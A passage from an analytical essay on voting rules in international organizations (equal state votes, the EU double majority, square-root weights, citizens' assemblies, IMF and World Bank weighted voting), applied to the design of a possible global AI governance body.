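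Kelsen's argument establishes only what states may agree to. A very lopsided treaty would pass his test if every party signed it, even if some could not realistically stay out. He had also criticized the phrase "sovereign equality," but the Charter's drafters kept it.

### Microstates and the cost of admitting them

When every state has an equal vote, it matters a good deal who counts as a state. In 1920 Liechtenstein, with a population of about ten thousand, applied to join the League of Nations. A League committee agreed that it was legally sovereign but concluded that it could not carry out all the obligations of membership, because it had no army and had handed some sovereign functions, such as customs and diplomatic representation, to other states. Only Switzerland voted to admit it, and the Assembly turned it down. In the same month the Assembly admitted Luxembourg, which was also small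 but much larger than Liechtenstein.

The League had more reason than the UN to be cautious about admitting small states, because its Assembly generally needed unanimity and each new member was another potential veto. In the UN General Assembly, a new small member only slightly dilutes the votes of the others.

The question returned in the 1960s, as small colonies became independent. U Thant, the Secretary-General, suggested in 1967 that a territory's right to independence need not include full UN membership. In 1969 the United States proposed a class of associate members that would take part in meetings but not vote, hold office or pay dues. Britain suggested that very small states could join as members and voluntarily give up their votes. The Security Council set up a committee of experts to study the matter, but it never produced an agreed plan.

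Both proposals conflicted with Article 18 of the Charter, which gives every member one vote. Any population threshold would also have separated states that differed by only a few thousand people. Some very small states chose to stay out of the UN for a while. Nauru became independent in 1968 and joined in 1999. Liechtenstein joined in 1990, seventy years after the League refused it, with the same single vote as every other member.

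A new organization could use the logic of the associate plan, which separated participation from voting and matched fewer rights with fewer duties. A new treaty would not have to work around Article 18. Its founders would still have to persuade the microstates to sign, and those states could fairly ask why a state with 900,000 people should have no vote when one with 1.1 million has a full vote.

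### Equal states and unequal persons

When each state has one vote, people in small states have much more voting weight than people in large ones. In the extreme case, a Tuvaluan counts for far more than an Indian, whether one compares the two countries' populations or a citizen's chance of affecting a result.

Defenders of equal voting often point to federations such as the United States, where each state has two senators even though California has nearly seventy times as many people as Wyoming. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because the ratio of India's population to Tuvalu's is more than two thousand times as large as that of California's to Wyoming's, and because the Senate shares its power with a House of Representatives whose seats follow population.

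A better reply is that votes are one source of influence among several. China and India bring markets, armies and large diplomatic services to any negotiation, while Tuvalu brings very little except its vote, so equal voting offsets an existing inequality. This reply is persuasive for China and India, but not for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has 116 million people, the same vote as Luxembourg and few other sources of influence. Equal voting is hardest on states that are both populous and poor. The argument from domination should trouble the rule's defenders in these cases, because others can dominate the people of these states.

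### Votes for aid

When each state has one vote, votes are cheapest to buy from small states. Aid worth $1,000 a person would cost about $9 million in Tuvalu and $1.5 trillion in India.

Donors do seem to win some votes with aid. *Does US aid buy UN General Assembly votes?* (Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele, 2008) covers 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 and separates US aid by type. Grants and general budget support were associated with more frequent voting alongside the United States. The study found no comparable pattern for the other large Western donors and Japan. The difference between types of aid suggests that the money influenced votes, since governments can spend budget support most freely. But donors also prefer to fund governments that already agree with them, which may explain part of the association. Governments can also trade their votes more easily when a resolution is not binding.

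The International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits, gives each member one vote whether or not it hunts whales. Its members include landlocked Mongolia and Mali. In 2001 a senior Japanese fisheries official told an Australian broadcaster that development aid was an important tool for winning support for whaling, but his government denied that it bought votes. In 2006 the commission voted 33 to 32 to adopt a declaration that its ban on commercial whaling was no longer necessary. Supporters included small Caribbean and Pacific states that received Japanese aid.

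The ban survived because lifting it takes three-quarters of the votes cast. With 65 members voting yes or no, the supporters needed 49 votes and had 33. Aid may have won them a symbolic majority, but they could not get the other 16 votes, which is a fair argument for high thresholds wherever votes are equal and the decision matters. Japan left the commission in 2019.

Defenders of equal votes blame the buyer, and say that taking votes away from small states would punish the seller and leave the buyer stronger. This is a reasonable point about blame, but it doesn't remove the incentive to buy votes. A secret ballot would weaken that incentive, because a donor could no longer check how the state it paid had voted. The Assembly already uses secret ballots for elections. Using them for ordinary decisions would also prevent citizens from checking how their own government voted, which is a serious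 drawback.

### When large payers refuse

In the early 1980s the 71 states that paid the UN's minimum contribution together supplied 0.71% of its regular budget, while the United States supplied 25%. The Charter lets those 71 states outvote the United States on how to spend the money, and large payers have repeatedly refused to accept such decisions.

The Soviet Union and France refused to pay for peacekeeping operations that they opposed, and by 1964 the Soviet Union owed enough to lose its vote under Article 19. The United States wanted the Assembly to apply the rule. To avoid a rupture, the Assembly held almost its whole session that year without formal votes, and in 1965 the United States dropped its demand. The United States later became a debtor itself, and the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *General Assembly* puts it at the head of the countries in arrears, which Secretaries-General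 have often warned could lose their votes.

In 1985 the US Congress ordered a cut in the American contribution, from 25% to 20% of the UN budget, unless the UN gave members votes on budgetary matters in proportion to what they paid. The Assembly kept equal votes, but in 1986 it told its budget committee to seek the "broadest possible agreement" before sending anything on to it. United Nations records show that the Assembly adopted every budgetary resolution without a vote from its 1989 session to its 1994 session. The United States, as the largest payer, had gained something close to a veto over spending without any change to the text of Article 18.

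In 2011 UNESCO's members admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. The United States, which paid 22% of the budget, stopped paying at once, as US law required. It left in 2018, returned in 2023, and in 2025 announced that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

These cases show that equal votes can't make a large contributor pay, but it is less clear whether they count against equal voting in particular. China, India, Brazil and Russia voted to admit Palestine, so voting by population would have produced the same quarrel. Forethought attributes the American absence from the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the deep ocean floor, to the lack of weighted voting there. That can't be the whole explanation, since a 1994 revision guaranteed the United States a seat on the authority's council and the Senate has still not approved the treaty. Defenders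 of equal voting add that UN contributions broadly follow capacity to pay, so a poor state's small payment may be as great a burden as a rich state's large one.

### A seat at the table for AI

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, examined seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN. They included the principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and the declaration from the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The report found that seven countries took part in all seven initiatives and that 118, mostly in the global South, took part in none. In the General Assembly, those 118 countries would have more than enough votes to pass an ordinary resolution but would be eleven short of a two-thirds majority.

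Secretary-General António Guterres said, "Every nation needs a seat at the table", at the launch of the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The advisory body's finding supports this view, because decisions about AI can affect people in all 118 countries whose governments had no part in the seven initiatives.

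But a state can have a seat without having an equal vote. Every IMF member has a seat of some kind, and Kelsen's argument allows a treaty to admit all states and weight their votes differently. The finding about the 118 concerns membership, so the case for one vote per state also depends on the arguments about domination and consent.

That further case is easy to make for an AI body that only advises, because powerful states give up little by accepting equal votes. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted without a vote a nonbinding resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which the United States had proposed.

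An inspectorate would be a harder case for equal voting. If all UN members joined with one vote each, the 37 microstates would cast 19% of the votes on whether to send inspectors into a host state's data centers. A host that wanted to avoid inspection might try to win them over with free access to an advanced model, which would be cheaper than aid and would cost very little for a country of ten thousand people. If opening an inspection required three-quarters of the votes, the host could block it with just over a quarter. This is a further reason to keep that threshold low, even if new obligations need a high one.

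## Votes by population and the European Union's double majority

The most direct alternative to one vote per state is to give each government as many votes as its country has people. Worldometer's estimates for 2026 put the world's population at about 8.3 billion, so the votes would divide as follows:

| State | Population | Share of votes by population | Share with one vote per state |
|---|---|---|---|
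| India | 1.48 billion | 17.8% | 0.5% |
| China | 1.41 billion | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| United States | 349 million | 4.2% | 0.5% |
| Nigeria | 242 million | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| Tuvalu | about 10,000 | 0.0001% | 0.5% |

If votes were proportional to population, seven states could pass a decision by simple majority against the other 186 members of the United Nations. India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together have 51% of the world's people. With a two-thirds threshold, India and China could together block any decision, because they have about 35%. The United States hosts more frontier compute than any other country but would have fewer than a quarter of China's votes, so it seems very unlikely to join an AI inspectorate on those terms.

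Population is also hard to measure. Nigeria last completed a census in 2006 and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1984, so their votes would depend on estimates that every government would have a reason to dispute.

No major intergovernmental organization votes by population alone. The European Union comes closest with its double majority, which requires separate majorities of states and of population.

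### The Council's rule, step by step

The Council of the EU brings together ministers from the 27 member states and passes most EU laws jointly with the elected European Parliament. Since November 2014 it has taken most decisions under Article 16(4) of the Treaty on European Union, which works like this:

1. Count the states in favor. They must make up at least 55% of the members and number at least 15. With 27 members, 55% already means 15 states, so the second condition currently adds nothing.
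2. Add up the populations of those states. They must have at least 65% of the EU's people, which is about 293 million out of 450 million.
3. If the proposal fails only the population test, count the states that did not support it. If there are three or fewer, the proposal passes anyway, because a blocking minority must include at least four states.

Only votes in favor count, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no.

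The figures here and below use the EU statistical office's populations for January 2025. Germany, France and Italy have 47% of the EU's people and could block anything if the third step did not exist. With it, the other 24 states can outvote them with only 53% of the population. This protection is fairly weak, since the three need just one more state to block, even one as small as Malta. Small states can also block through the first step, because any 13 states are enough and the 13 least populous have less than 10% of the EU's people.

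*Double Majority and Generalized Brexit* (2018) points out that the EU's double majority is not a weighted voting system, since no single set of vote weights with a single threshold would produce the same results. Sascha Kurz and Stefan Napel proved in 2015 that reproducing the rule takes at least seven weighted systems, all of which a proposal must pass.

The rule is stricter when the Council acts without a proposal from the European Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief. It then needs 72% of the states, or 20 of the 27, still with 65% of the population. The EEC's four-state requirement of 1958 likewise applied when the Council acted without a Commission proposal.

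Some matters still need unanimity. Forethought lists security and tax, and the treaties also require it for admitting new members, setting the long-term budget and changing the treaties. Governments fight over which category a decision belongs to. For several years the EU renewed its freeze on Russian central bank assets every six months by unanimity, which gave Hungary a recurring veto. In December 2025 the Council switched to an emergency economic power that needs only a double majority and extended the freeze over the objections of Hungary and Slovakia. The drafters of an AI treaty should expect similar disputes over whether, for example, a limit on chip exports counts as trade or security.

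### One state that changed a result

In January 2026 the Council approved the signing of a trade agreement with Mercosur, a South American trade bloc. France, Poland, Austria, Hungary and Ireland voted against, and Belgium abstained. The other 21 states had 309 million people, or 68.6% of the EU's population, so the proposal passed both tests.

Italy withheld its support in December, then backed the agreement after the Commission offered farmers earlier access to EU funds. If Italy had voted no, 20 states, nearly three-quarters of the members, would still have supported the agreement. But those states have only 55.6% of the population, and the seven others would have been more than enough for a blocking minority. With one vote per state, Italy's choice would not have changed the result. The population test gave Italy a strong bargaining position because the opponents already had close to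 35% of the population.

Votes as close as this are unusual. Studies of the Council's published votes since the 1990s have generally found no recorded opposition in about two-thirds to four-fifths of the cases where the rules allowed a majority to outvote a minority. Simon Hix and Sara Hagemann found in 2015 that Britain had been on the losing side in about 12% of votes since 2009, more often than any other member. Ministers usually keep negotiating until everyone can accept the text. But they know who could be outvoted, so the rule affects the terms of the compromise even when nobody uses it.

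### Who gained when the rule changed

The double majority replaced voting weights set in the 2001 Treaty of Nice. Forethought notes that governments negotiated those weights instead of deriving them from an objective measure. Germany, France, Italy and Britain had 29 votes each, although Germany had about 20 million more people than any of the others. Spain and Poland had 27 each and Malta had 3. Once the EU had 27 members, a proposal needed 255 of the 345 votes and the support of a majority of the states. Any member could also ask for a check that the supporting states represented at least 62% of the EU's population.

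Germany gained most from the change. Under the Nice rule it had barely more votes than Poland, while under the population test it counts for 2.3 times as much. The smallest states also gained, because Malta counts as much as Germany in the count of states. Spain, Poland and middle-sized members such as Belgium lost influence relative to Germany and the smallest states.

The new rule also makes decisions much easier to reach. If every state voted by coin toss, about 2% of proposals would pass under the Nice rule and about 13% under the double majority. Poland's chance of deciding a vote rises from roughly 3% to roughly 10%, while Germany's rises from about 3% to about 21% and Malta's from 0.4% to about 3%. So Poland has a smaller share of the power in a body that can do considerably more. Whether Poland is worse off depends on whether it mainly wants to pass laws or block them, and in the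 negotiations it mainly wanted to be able to block them.

The rule can also produce odd results when membership changes. *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit* calculates that some remaining members lost power when Britain left, even though the departure of a large state left fewer members to share it.

### The Jagiellonian Compromise

In 2004 Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski, of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, proposed a simpler rule based on Penrose's argument that a nation's voting power should grow with the square root of its population. Each state's vote weight would be the square root of its population, and a proposal would need a single majority of these weights, with no separate count of states. The threshold, as a share of all the votes, would be

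½ × [1 + √(N₁ + N₂ + …) ÷ (√N₁ + √N₂ + …)]

where N₁, N₂ and so on are the members' populations.

Penrose's argument did not show how to get from voting power to vote weights, and the formula does. If every state votes by tossing a coin, the total weight of the yes votes roughly follows a bell curve centered on half the total weight. A state decides the result if the other states' yes votes fall short of the threshold by no more than its own weight. Its voting power is therefore the area under a strip of the curve as wide as its weight. Where the curve bends, that area is not quite proportional to the width, so heavy states get more or less power than their weight would suggest. The formula puts the threshold one standard deviation from the center, where the curve is almost straight, so every state's voting power is nearly proportional to its weight.

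*Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) gives the threshold as 62.0% for 25 members and 61.5% for 27. With today's populations it comes to 61.6%. *Invariably Suboptimal* (2008) instead defines the best fit by least squares and gets 64.7%. When a new state joins, the EU would only have to calculate the square root of that state's population and a new threshold, which would spare governments another negotiation like the one at Nice.

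| State | Share of votes under Nice | Share of population now | Share of square-root votes now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 8.4% | 18.6% | 10.0% |
| France | 8.4% | 15.2% | 9.0% |
| Poland | 7.8% | 8.1% | 6.6% |
| Belgium | 3.5% | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| Malta | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The Mercosur vote shows how the two rules differ. With square-root weights, the 21 states that supported the agreement would have had 71% of the votes. If Italy had voted no, the remaining 20 would still have had 63%, enough to pass it.

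About 50 scientists endorsed the proposal in an open letter to EU governments in 2004. Sweden had already suggested weights based on square roots during the negotiations before Nice. Poland's government campaigned for the proposal at the June 2007 Brussels summit under the slogan "square root or death", even though it would have given Poland less power than the Nice weights did. *Voting in the European Union* acknowledges a significant reduction for Poland and Spain but argues that both would remain among the "big countries".

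The other governments refused because they had already agreed on the double majority in a constitutional treaty signed in 2004 and did not want to reopen the bargain. Germany would have given up most of what it had gained. The proposal was probably also hurt because Poland, its champion, had the most to lose from the double majority, and because most ministers would have struggled to explain a square root to their voters. Poland got a delay instead. The new rule took effect in 2014, but any member could ask for a vote under the Nice rule until March 2017. Since then, states that fall short of a blocking minority but reach 55% of the numbers needed for one have been able to require the Council to keep discussing a proposal.

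Supporters of the scheme could have made it more familiar by also requiring a certain number of states to agree. But *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007) finds that if that number is large, the scheme stays close to Penrose's ideal only when the threshold for the weighted votes is high, and the Council would then pass very little.

The strongest mathematical objection is that people in the same country do not vote independently. This favors weights closer to population, so the double majority's population test is easier to defend than the scientists acknowledged in their letter. The objection had little influence on the governments.

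### Does a population vote represent people?

The claim that population weights treat people as equals is appealing because of its link to national democracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Democracy* says a state earns legitimacy by giving citizens an "equal say" in how its laws are made. But in an international body, governments cast the votes, and many of them have never consulted their citizens.

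The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that rates political systems, reported in 2025 that 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies. That count includes India, where elections are still competitive, but the figure would be more than half even without it. One reply is that equal voting has the same defect, since governments cast those votes too. Another is that population still indicates how many people a decision can hurt, and even an unelected government has some interest in keeping its people safe. Both replies are fair, but they support population only as a rough measure of what is at stake, not as a way of giving people a voice.

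A treaty could reserve full voting rights for governments that hold free elections. The EU admits only democracies and can suspend the votes of a member that seriously breaches its basic values, although it has never done so. A global AI body with this condition would deny full voting rights to China, one of the few states whose cooperation it would most need.

Even an elected government casts all its country's votes one way. If a bare majority in each of the world's seven most populous states favored a proposal and nobody else did, it would pass a population vote with the support of about a quarter of humanity. In the EU, a proposal backed by governments representing 65% of the population might have the support of only a third of the population. The EU partly corrects for this by requiring most laws to pass the Parliament, whose members sit by party and can vote against their own governments.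 But the Parliament's seats are not proportional to population. Malta has one for every 96,000 people and Germany has one for every 870,000.

### Could the world use the EU's rule?

The EU's percentages would fit the UN better than one might expect. India has about the same share of the world's people as Germany has of the EU's, and India and China together have about the same share as Germany and France. If the 193 UN members adopted the EU's percentages, a decision would need the support of 107 states with 65% of the population. The 87 least populous states could block it with under 3% of the world's people. India, China and the United States could also block it with any fourth state. The minimum of four states for blocking a decision would be very easy to meet in an organization with 37 microstates.

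O'Neill and Peleg favor requiring separate majorities of members and of weighted votes, partly because of the symbolism. They argue that a voting method symbolizes how a group is ordered, and that a decision seems more legitimate to the people who must carry it out if the symbolism is appropriate. A double majority explicitly counts both states and people, which is an advantage in a negotiation between Tuvalu and India because neither has to concede that the other's principle is the right one.

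The world lacks the EU's integration. EU members have a common court, shared funds and an elected parliament, and they vote on hundreds of measures a year, so a government that loses a vote on fishing can expect to win one on farming. An AI body might take only a few major decisions a year, so a state that lost one would have little chance of making up for it. EU members also kept their vetoes over security, even after decades of cooperation, and many governments would regard inspections of frontier compute as a security matter. The European example therefore supports a double majority for technical standards much more strongly than one for an inspectorate.

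### A global citizens' assembly on AI

If the problem is that governments vote on people's behalf, one response is to leave governments out. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly on the most advanced AI. Landemore, a Yale political theorist who studies assemblies of ordinary people, wrote the essay with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador.

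The essay compares the race between AI companies, and between Washington and Beijing, to a stag hunt. In this game, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, and each is tempted to settle for a hare because the others might do the same. Everyone would prefer the stag, so the hunters need assurance that the others will cooperate rather than coercion. For AI, Landemore and Tang argue, this assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators hired by the companies cannot be that witness for a rival government. The assembly would be independent of the companies and national governments, and would reflect the diversity of the world's people.

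Landemore sets out a longer plan in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published the month before. It starts with a mass consultation through AI chatbots, continues with online deliberation between people, and ends with national assemblies that feed into a global one, ideally convened by the UN. The resulting text would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments damage their reputations by ignoring.

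A lottery would treat people more equally than any of the voting rules above. An assembly of 1,000 people drawn at random from the world's population would have about 178 Indians, 170 Chinese, 42 Americans and 29 Nigerians. Members would not vote as national blocs, so minorities within each country would have a voice. A Tuvaluan would appear in about one assembly in 800. Reserving places for small countries could fix this, but would make the lottery somewhat less equal. On a smaller scale, the Global Assembly of 2021 brought together about 100 people chosen by lottery to discuss climate change.

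However, participants from authoritarian countries might not feel free to speak, and whoever chose the experts and wrote the questions would have a lot of influence. Landemore acknowledges that the chatbot stage has further problems. Users of AI services may not be representative, and *The Economist* found that AI models often express more extreme values than the average person in the countries surveyed.

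The stag hunt model is also disputable. If either government believes that winning the race is worth more than a shared slowdown, it has no reason to cooperate, however credible the witness is. An assembly without legal power cannot replace a vote on whether to inspect a data center, but before the vote it could show what informed people in many countries want and make it harder for their governments to claim otherwise.

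### What people in six countries wanted from the UN

Arguments about representing people rarely include evidence of what those people would choose. *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations* (Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera, 2022) provides some from a 2019 online survey experiment with 7,610 people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States. The sample was drawn from panels of volunteers and matched to each country's population by age, gender and region.

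Each respondent chose between alternative versions of the UN that varied in nine aspects of their design, including who makes decisions, how votes are divided among countries, who has a veto and which decisions are binding. By varying the combinations of features, the researchers could estimate how much each feature by itself made people more likely to choose a version. This is more informative than asking whether people want a "fairer" UN, because respondents have to trade features off against each other.

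*Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*, the researchers' summary in Good Authority, reports that people preferred either of two new chambers to the present system, which represents only governments. The directly elected chamber was more popular than the one made up of national parliamentarians. Respondents also favored binding decisions on important economic and environmental matters. The least popular option in every country was to make decisions binding only on states that choose to accept them, which is roughly how most General Assembly resolutions work now.

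Respondents in China, Russia and the United States tended to support their governments' veto power, while those in the other three countries disliked it. On average, neither group wanted to abolish the veto, and both favored extending it to other major countries. More generally, Ghassim and colleagues found that support for a reform varied with whether the respondent's country would gain or lose influence. Asking citizens instead of governments therefore does not remove national self-interest from the choice of a voting rule. The sample also contained no small states, whose people would lose the most from votes by population.

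*Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (Ghassim and Pauli, 2024) reports a larger survey, of more than 42,000 people in 17 countries, in which one result depended on how the countries were weighted. When the question gave no details about the world government, a majority opposed it if each country counted equally, but not if countries counted by population, because support was higher in populous countries. When the question described the government as democratic, or as limited to global problems such as climate change, clear majorities favored it under both weightings. The United States was the exception, with no majority for any version.

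People can support a reform in a survey without demanding it. Ghassim reports in *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* that, in experiments on a similar number of people, most did not see global governance as highly undemocratic. An AI body with an elected chamber might well be popular, but governments that preferred to keep the votes would probably face little public pressure to create one.

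## Votes by financial contribution at the IMF and the World Bank

The IMF and the World Bank, a development lender, give most of the votes to the members that contribute most of the money. India has about 90 times as many votes as Tuvalu in the IMF, though the ratio of their populations is far larger.

### From an economy to a number of votes

Each IMF member has a quota, a sum of money that sets what it must pay in, guides how much it can borrow and determines most of its votes. Work on a member's quota starts with a formula:

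calculated share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each of the four inputs is the country's share of the world total. The IMF measures GDP with a 60% weight on market exchange rates and a 40% weight on rates adjusted for local prices. Openness is the sum of a country's current payments to and receipts from the rest of the world. Variability is how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate, a rough sign that it may need to borrow. Reserves are its holdings of foreign currency and gold.

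Raising each country's score to the power of 0.95 narrows the gap between large and small economies. A score 2,000 times as high as another becomes about 1,370 times as high. The IMF then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

Governments negotiate the actual quotas, using the formula only as a guide. They can agree on increases that it does not call for, and the IMF (2010) lists ad hoc increases for 54 members in one round of reform.

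An IMF member gets one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs) of its quota. The SDR is the IMF's unit of account, worth about $1.30 at the end of 2024. Every member also gets the same number of basic votes. Together, these make up 5.502% of all votes, a share the IMF fixed in a 2008 reform.

The April 2025 vote table in the IMF's *Appendix I. International Reserves* (2025) gives a total of 5,041,052 votes. Basic votes make up 5.502% of that total and are divided equally among the 191 members, so each member has 1,452.

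| | Tuvalu | Ethiopia | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota (millions of SDRs) | 2.5 | 300.7 | 30,483 | 82,994 |
| Votes from quota | 25 | 3,007 | 304,829 | 829,942 |
| Basic votes | 1,452 | 1,452 | 1,452 | 1,452 |
| Total votes | 1,477 | 4,459 | 306,281 | 831,394 |
| Share of all votes | 0.03% | 0.09% | 6.08% | 16.49% |

Basic votes make up 98% of Tuvalu's total and almost none of the United States' total, so the United States has only 563 times as many votes as Tuvalu even though its quota is 33,000 times as large.

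The IMF's founders gave every member 250 basic votes, which together made up about 11% of the total. Quotas then grew for sixty years while the 250 stayed the same, and by the 2000s the share of basic votes had fallen to about 2%. Small members lost most of the protection these votes gave them, although no one had voted to remove it. The 2008 reform tripled the number of basic votes and, more usefully, set them at a fixed percentage of total votes.

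### Why 16.5% of the votes is a veto

IMF loans need a simple majority of the votes cast, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*. Some financial decisions need 70%, and changing quotas or amending the IMF's treaty needs 85%. The United States can block those changes alone, because all the other members together have 83.5% of the votes.

No other member can block an 85% decision alone, but a group with more than 15% of the votes can. Germany, France, Britain and Italy together have 16.4%. Japan, China and India fall just short with 14.8%. The original five BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) have 14.1%, and the five that joined in 2024 and 2025 bring the total to 16.8%.

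An amendment also needs the agreement of three-fifths of the members, or 115 of the 191, so 77 small states could block one. The IMF therefore requires a double majority for amendments.

The IMF's original treaty required 80% of the votes for amendments, and members raised the threshold to 85% in 1978 as the American share declined toward 20%. The World Bank made the same change in 1989. A state that can veto changes to the rules can insist on a higher threshold as its share of the votes falls, and the United States has kept its veto this way through decades of relative decline.

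In power indices for the IMF published in 2002, the economist Dennis Leech found that under a simple majority, the United States had considerably more power than its share of the votes, at the expense of the other members. The pattern is similar for the 2025 votes, with the United States holding about 24% of the power on the Banzhaf index and China about 5.4%. A single large member among many smaller ones usually has more power than its share of the votes, because the smaller ones rarely all vote against it.

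When a decision needs 85% of the votes, the American share of the index drops to about 3%, roughly the same as Japan's, even though only the United States has a veto. This is because, if members voted by tossing coins, a proposal would almost never reach 85% without Japan either. The index does not capture the difference between a member whose support is nearly always needed and one whose support is always needed, which matters a good deal in a negotiation. With coin-toss voting, fewer than one proposal in 10,000 would pass, so the threshold lets the United States stop almost anything but achieve very little.

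### Twenty-five directors for 191 countries

Governors from every member state, usually finance ministers or central bankers, normally meet once a year. An Executive Board of 25 directors runs the IMF day to day. The United States, Japan, China, Germany, France, Britain and Saudi Arabia each elect their own director. The other 184 members form groups, called constituencies, that each elect one director. Three of those members took no part in the 2024 election.

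Tuvalu shares a director with 14 other countries, including South Korea and Australia. The director must cast all 190,379 of the group's votes as a block. South Korea and Australia have 81% of those votes, so if Tuvalu disagrees with them, its 1,477 votes will probably go to the side it opposes.

Italy, Canada, Brazil, India and Russia each hold a majority of the votes in their constituency. If those constituencies settled their positions by counting votes, the other 30 countries in them, including Greece, Ireland and Bangladesh, would have no voting power. Their influence depends on whether the dominant member is willing to consult them.

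Constituencies can also split up allies. The 27 EU countries have 25.5% of the votes, well above the American share, and would have a veto of their own if a single director represented them. But they are spread across nine constituencies, some of which include countries outside the EU. Spain belongs to a group with Mexico and Colombia, and Ireland to one with Canada and much of the Caribbean.

Forethought notes that formal votes on the Board are rare. The chair's "sense of the meeting" already reflects voting weights, so a count would add little. IMF management has no reason to propose a loan that the Board will reject, and a government that may need help next year has good reason not to antagonize the largest creditors. A director whose group is divided can express reservations in discussion, but in a formal vote could cast the group's votes only as a single block.

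Directors rarely hold formal votes, which makes it difficult to say how much the weights matter in practice. The directors chosen by the constituencies of the seven G7 countries, together with the Dutch-Belgian and Nordic-Baltic directors, have about 52% of the votes, so these nine can approve a loan without anyone else. Even without a formal vote, the other sixteen can work out that they would lose if the nine voted together.

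Voting weights occasionally determine an outcome publicly, as in April 2026, when the IMF welcomed Venezuela back after members with a majority of the voting power had established relations with its government.

### How the World Bank differs

The World Bank is a group of organizations with separate vote tables. Its main lender to governments, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, allocates votes by share of capital, plus a small allotment of basic votes. The World Bank's *United States* puts the American share of this bank's votes at 16.05% in April 2026. The United States can therefore block treaty amendments, which need 85%, but not capital increases, which need 75%.

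In 2016 the Bank's governors endorsed a formula to guide the division of shares. It gives 80% of the weight to GDP, measured with the same blend the IMF uses, and 20% to contributions to the International Development Association, the part of the Bank that lends and gives grants to the poorest countries. If two countries have equal economies, the one that contributes more to the Association has a stronger claim to shares.

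As at the IMF, the formula does not change members' votes by itself. Governors have to agree to issue new shares, and members have to pay for them. Governors last agreed to a large issue in 2018, which was to raise China's share of the votes from about 4.5% to 5.7%.

The Bank reviews its shareholding every five years, and a review was due in 2025. In April 2026 the United States held 16.05%, slightly more than the 15.9% expected from the 2018 agreement, so there was no sign by then of a shift away from the largest shareholder.

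The International Development Association, the World Bank's arm for the poorest countries, has its own mix of membership votes and votes for contributions. The United States holds 9.56% of the total. According to Forethought, amendments require three-fifths of the members with four-fifths of the votes, so no member has a veto.

The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, which insures foreign investors against political risks such as expropriation, has the most unusual arrangement. It adds votes so that developed and developing countries have equal totals as groups, though countries within each group still have different numbers of votes. Important decisions need two-thirds of the votes, from members with at least 55% of the shares, so neither a bloc of poor countries nor a handful of large shareholders can easily act alone. This is evidence that rich governments will put money into an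 organization without outvoting the recipients. But the agency sells insurance to private investors, many of them from rich countries, and its shareholders face smaller risks than those at the IMF.

### Will creditors lend without control?

One argument for weighting votes by financial contribution is that governments will not lend large sums if the borrowers can outvote them on the terms. Another is that weights based on members' economies can change as those economies do. The IMF's *Country Representation* contrasts the Fund with the General Assembly, saying that the Fund's decision making should reflect each member's position in the global economy.

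It is plausible that rich countries would not fund a body controlled by its recipients. The UN Capital Development Fund, which gave recipients control, failed when rich countries withheld their money. Lenders also have a legitimate interest in being repaid. A board dominated by borrowers might soften loan conditions until the money ran out, which would hurt the next country in trouble.

But the IMF can also borrow money, and lenders receive no votes for it. In 2023 it could borrow SDR 364 billion from 40 participants in a standing credit arrangement and another SDR 141 billion from 42 bilateral creditors. The total of SDR 505 billion exceeded the SDR 476 billion in quotas. Many governments were therefore willing to lend without receiving extra votes.

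The creditors lent on the condition that participants in the standing arrangement approve its activation by an 85% majority among themselves. The largest creditors also already had many votes through their quotas. Creditors seem to need protection, but a separate right to decide when their money becomes available can provide it without giving them more votes on the organization's other decisions.

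### China's missing votes

The evidence counts against the second part of the argument, that voting weights can follow the economy. On recent data, the quota formula gives China a calculated share of roughly 14%, but its actual share is 6.4%. Japan still has more votes than China, although its economy is less than a quarter the size of China's at market exchange rates.

At the end of April 2017, China had 6.09% of the votes at the IMF and the United States had 16.53%, according to an IMF vote table. Eight years later the figures were 6.08% and 16.49%.

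China's share can rise only if other members' shares fall, and any change needs 85% of the votes. Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, name American and Japanese reluctance to increase China's role as a major obstacle. Another obstacle is that applying the formula in full would probably end the American veto, which the United States can use to block the change. Because basic votes take up 5.5% of the total, a member needs about 15.8% of quotas to have more than 15% of the votes and therefore a veto, and the formula gives the United States around 15% of quotas.

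IMF members last agreed to a substantial shift in quota shares in December 2010. The agreement doubled total quotas and moved about six percentage points of quota share toward large emerging economies. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014) explains that key parts could not take effect without American approval. Congress approved the reform in December 2015, and it took effect the next month, more than five years after the agreement.

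The next two reviews did not realign shares. The fifteenth ended in 2020 without an increase. The sixteenth ended in December 2023 with a 50% increase agreed for every member's quota, which would leave shares unchanged. The increase takes effect only when members with 85% of quotas consent, and the IMF reported that members with 36.65% had done so by the end of October 2024. The Bretton Woods Committee's *BWC Backgrounder* notes that the US administration asked Congress to approve the package in its budget request for 2026.

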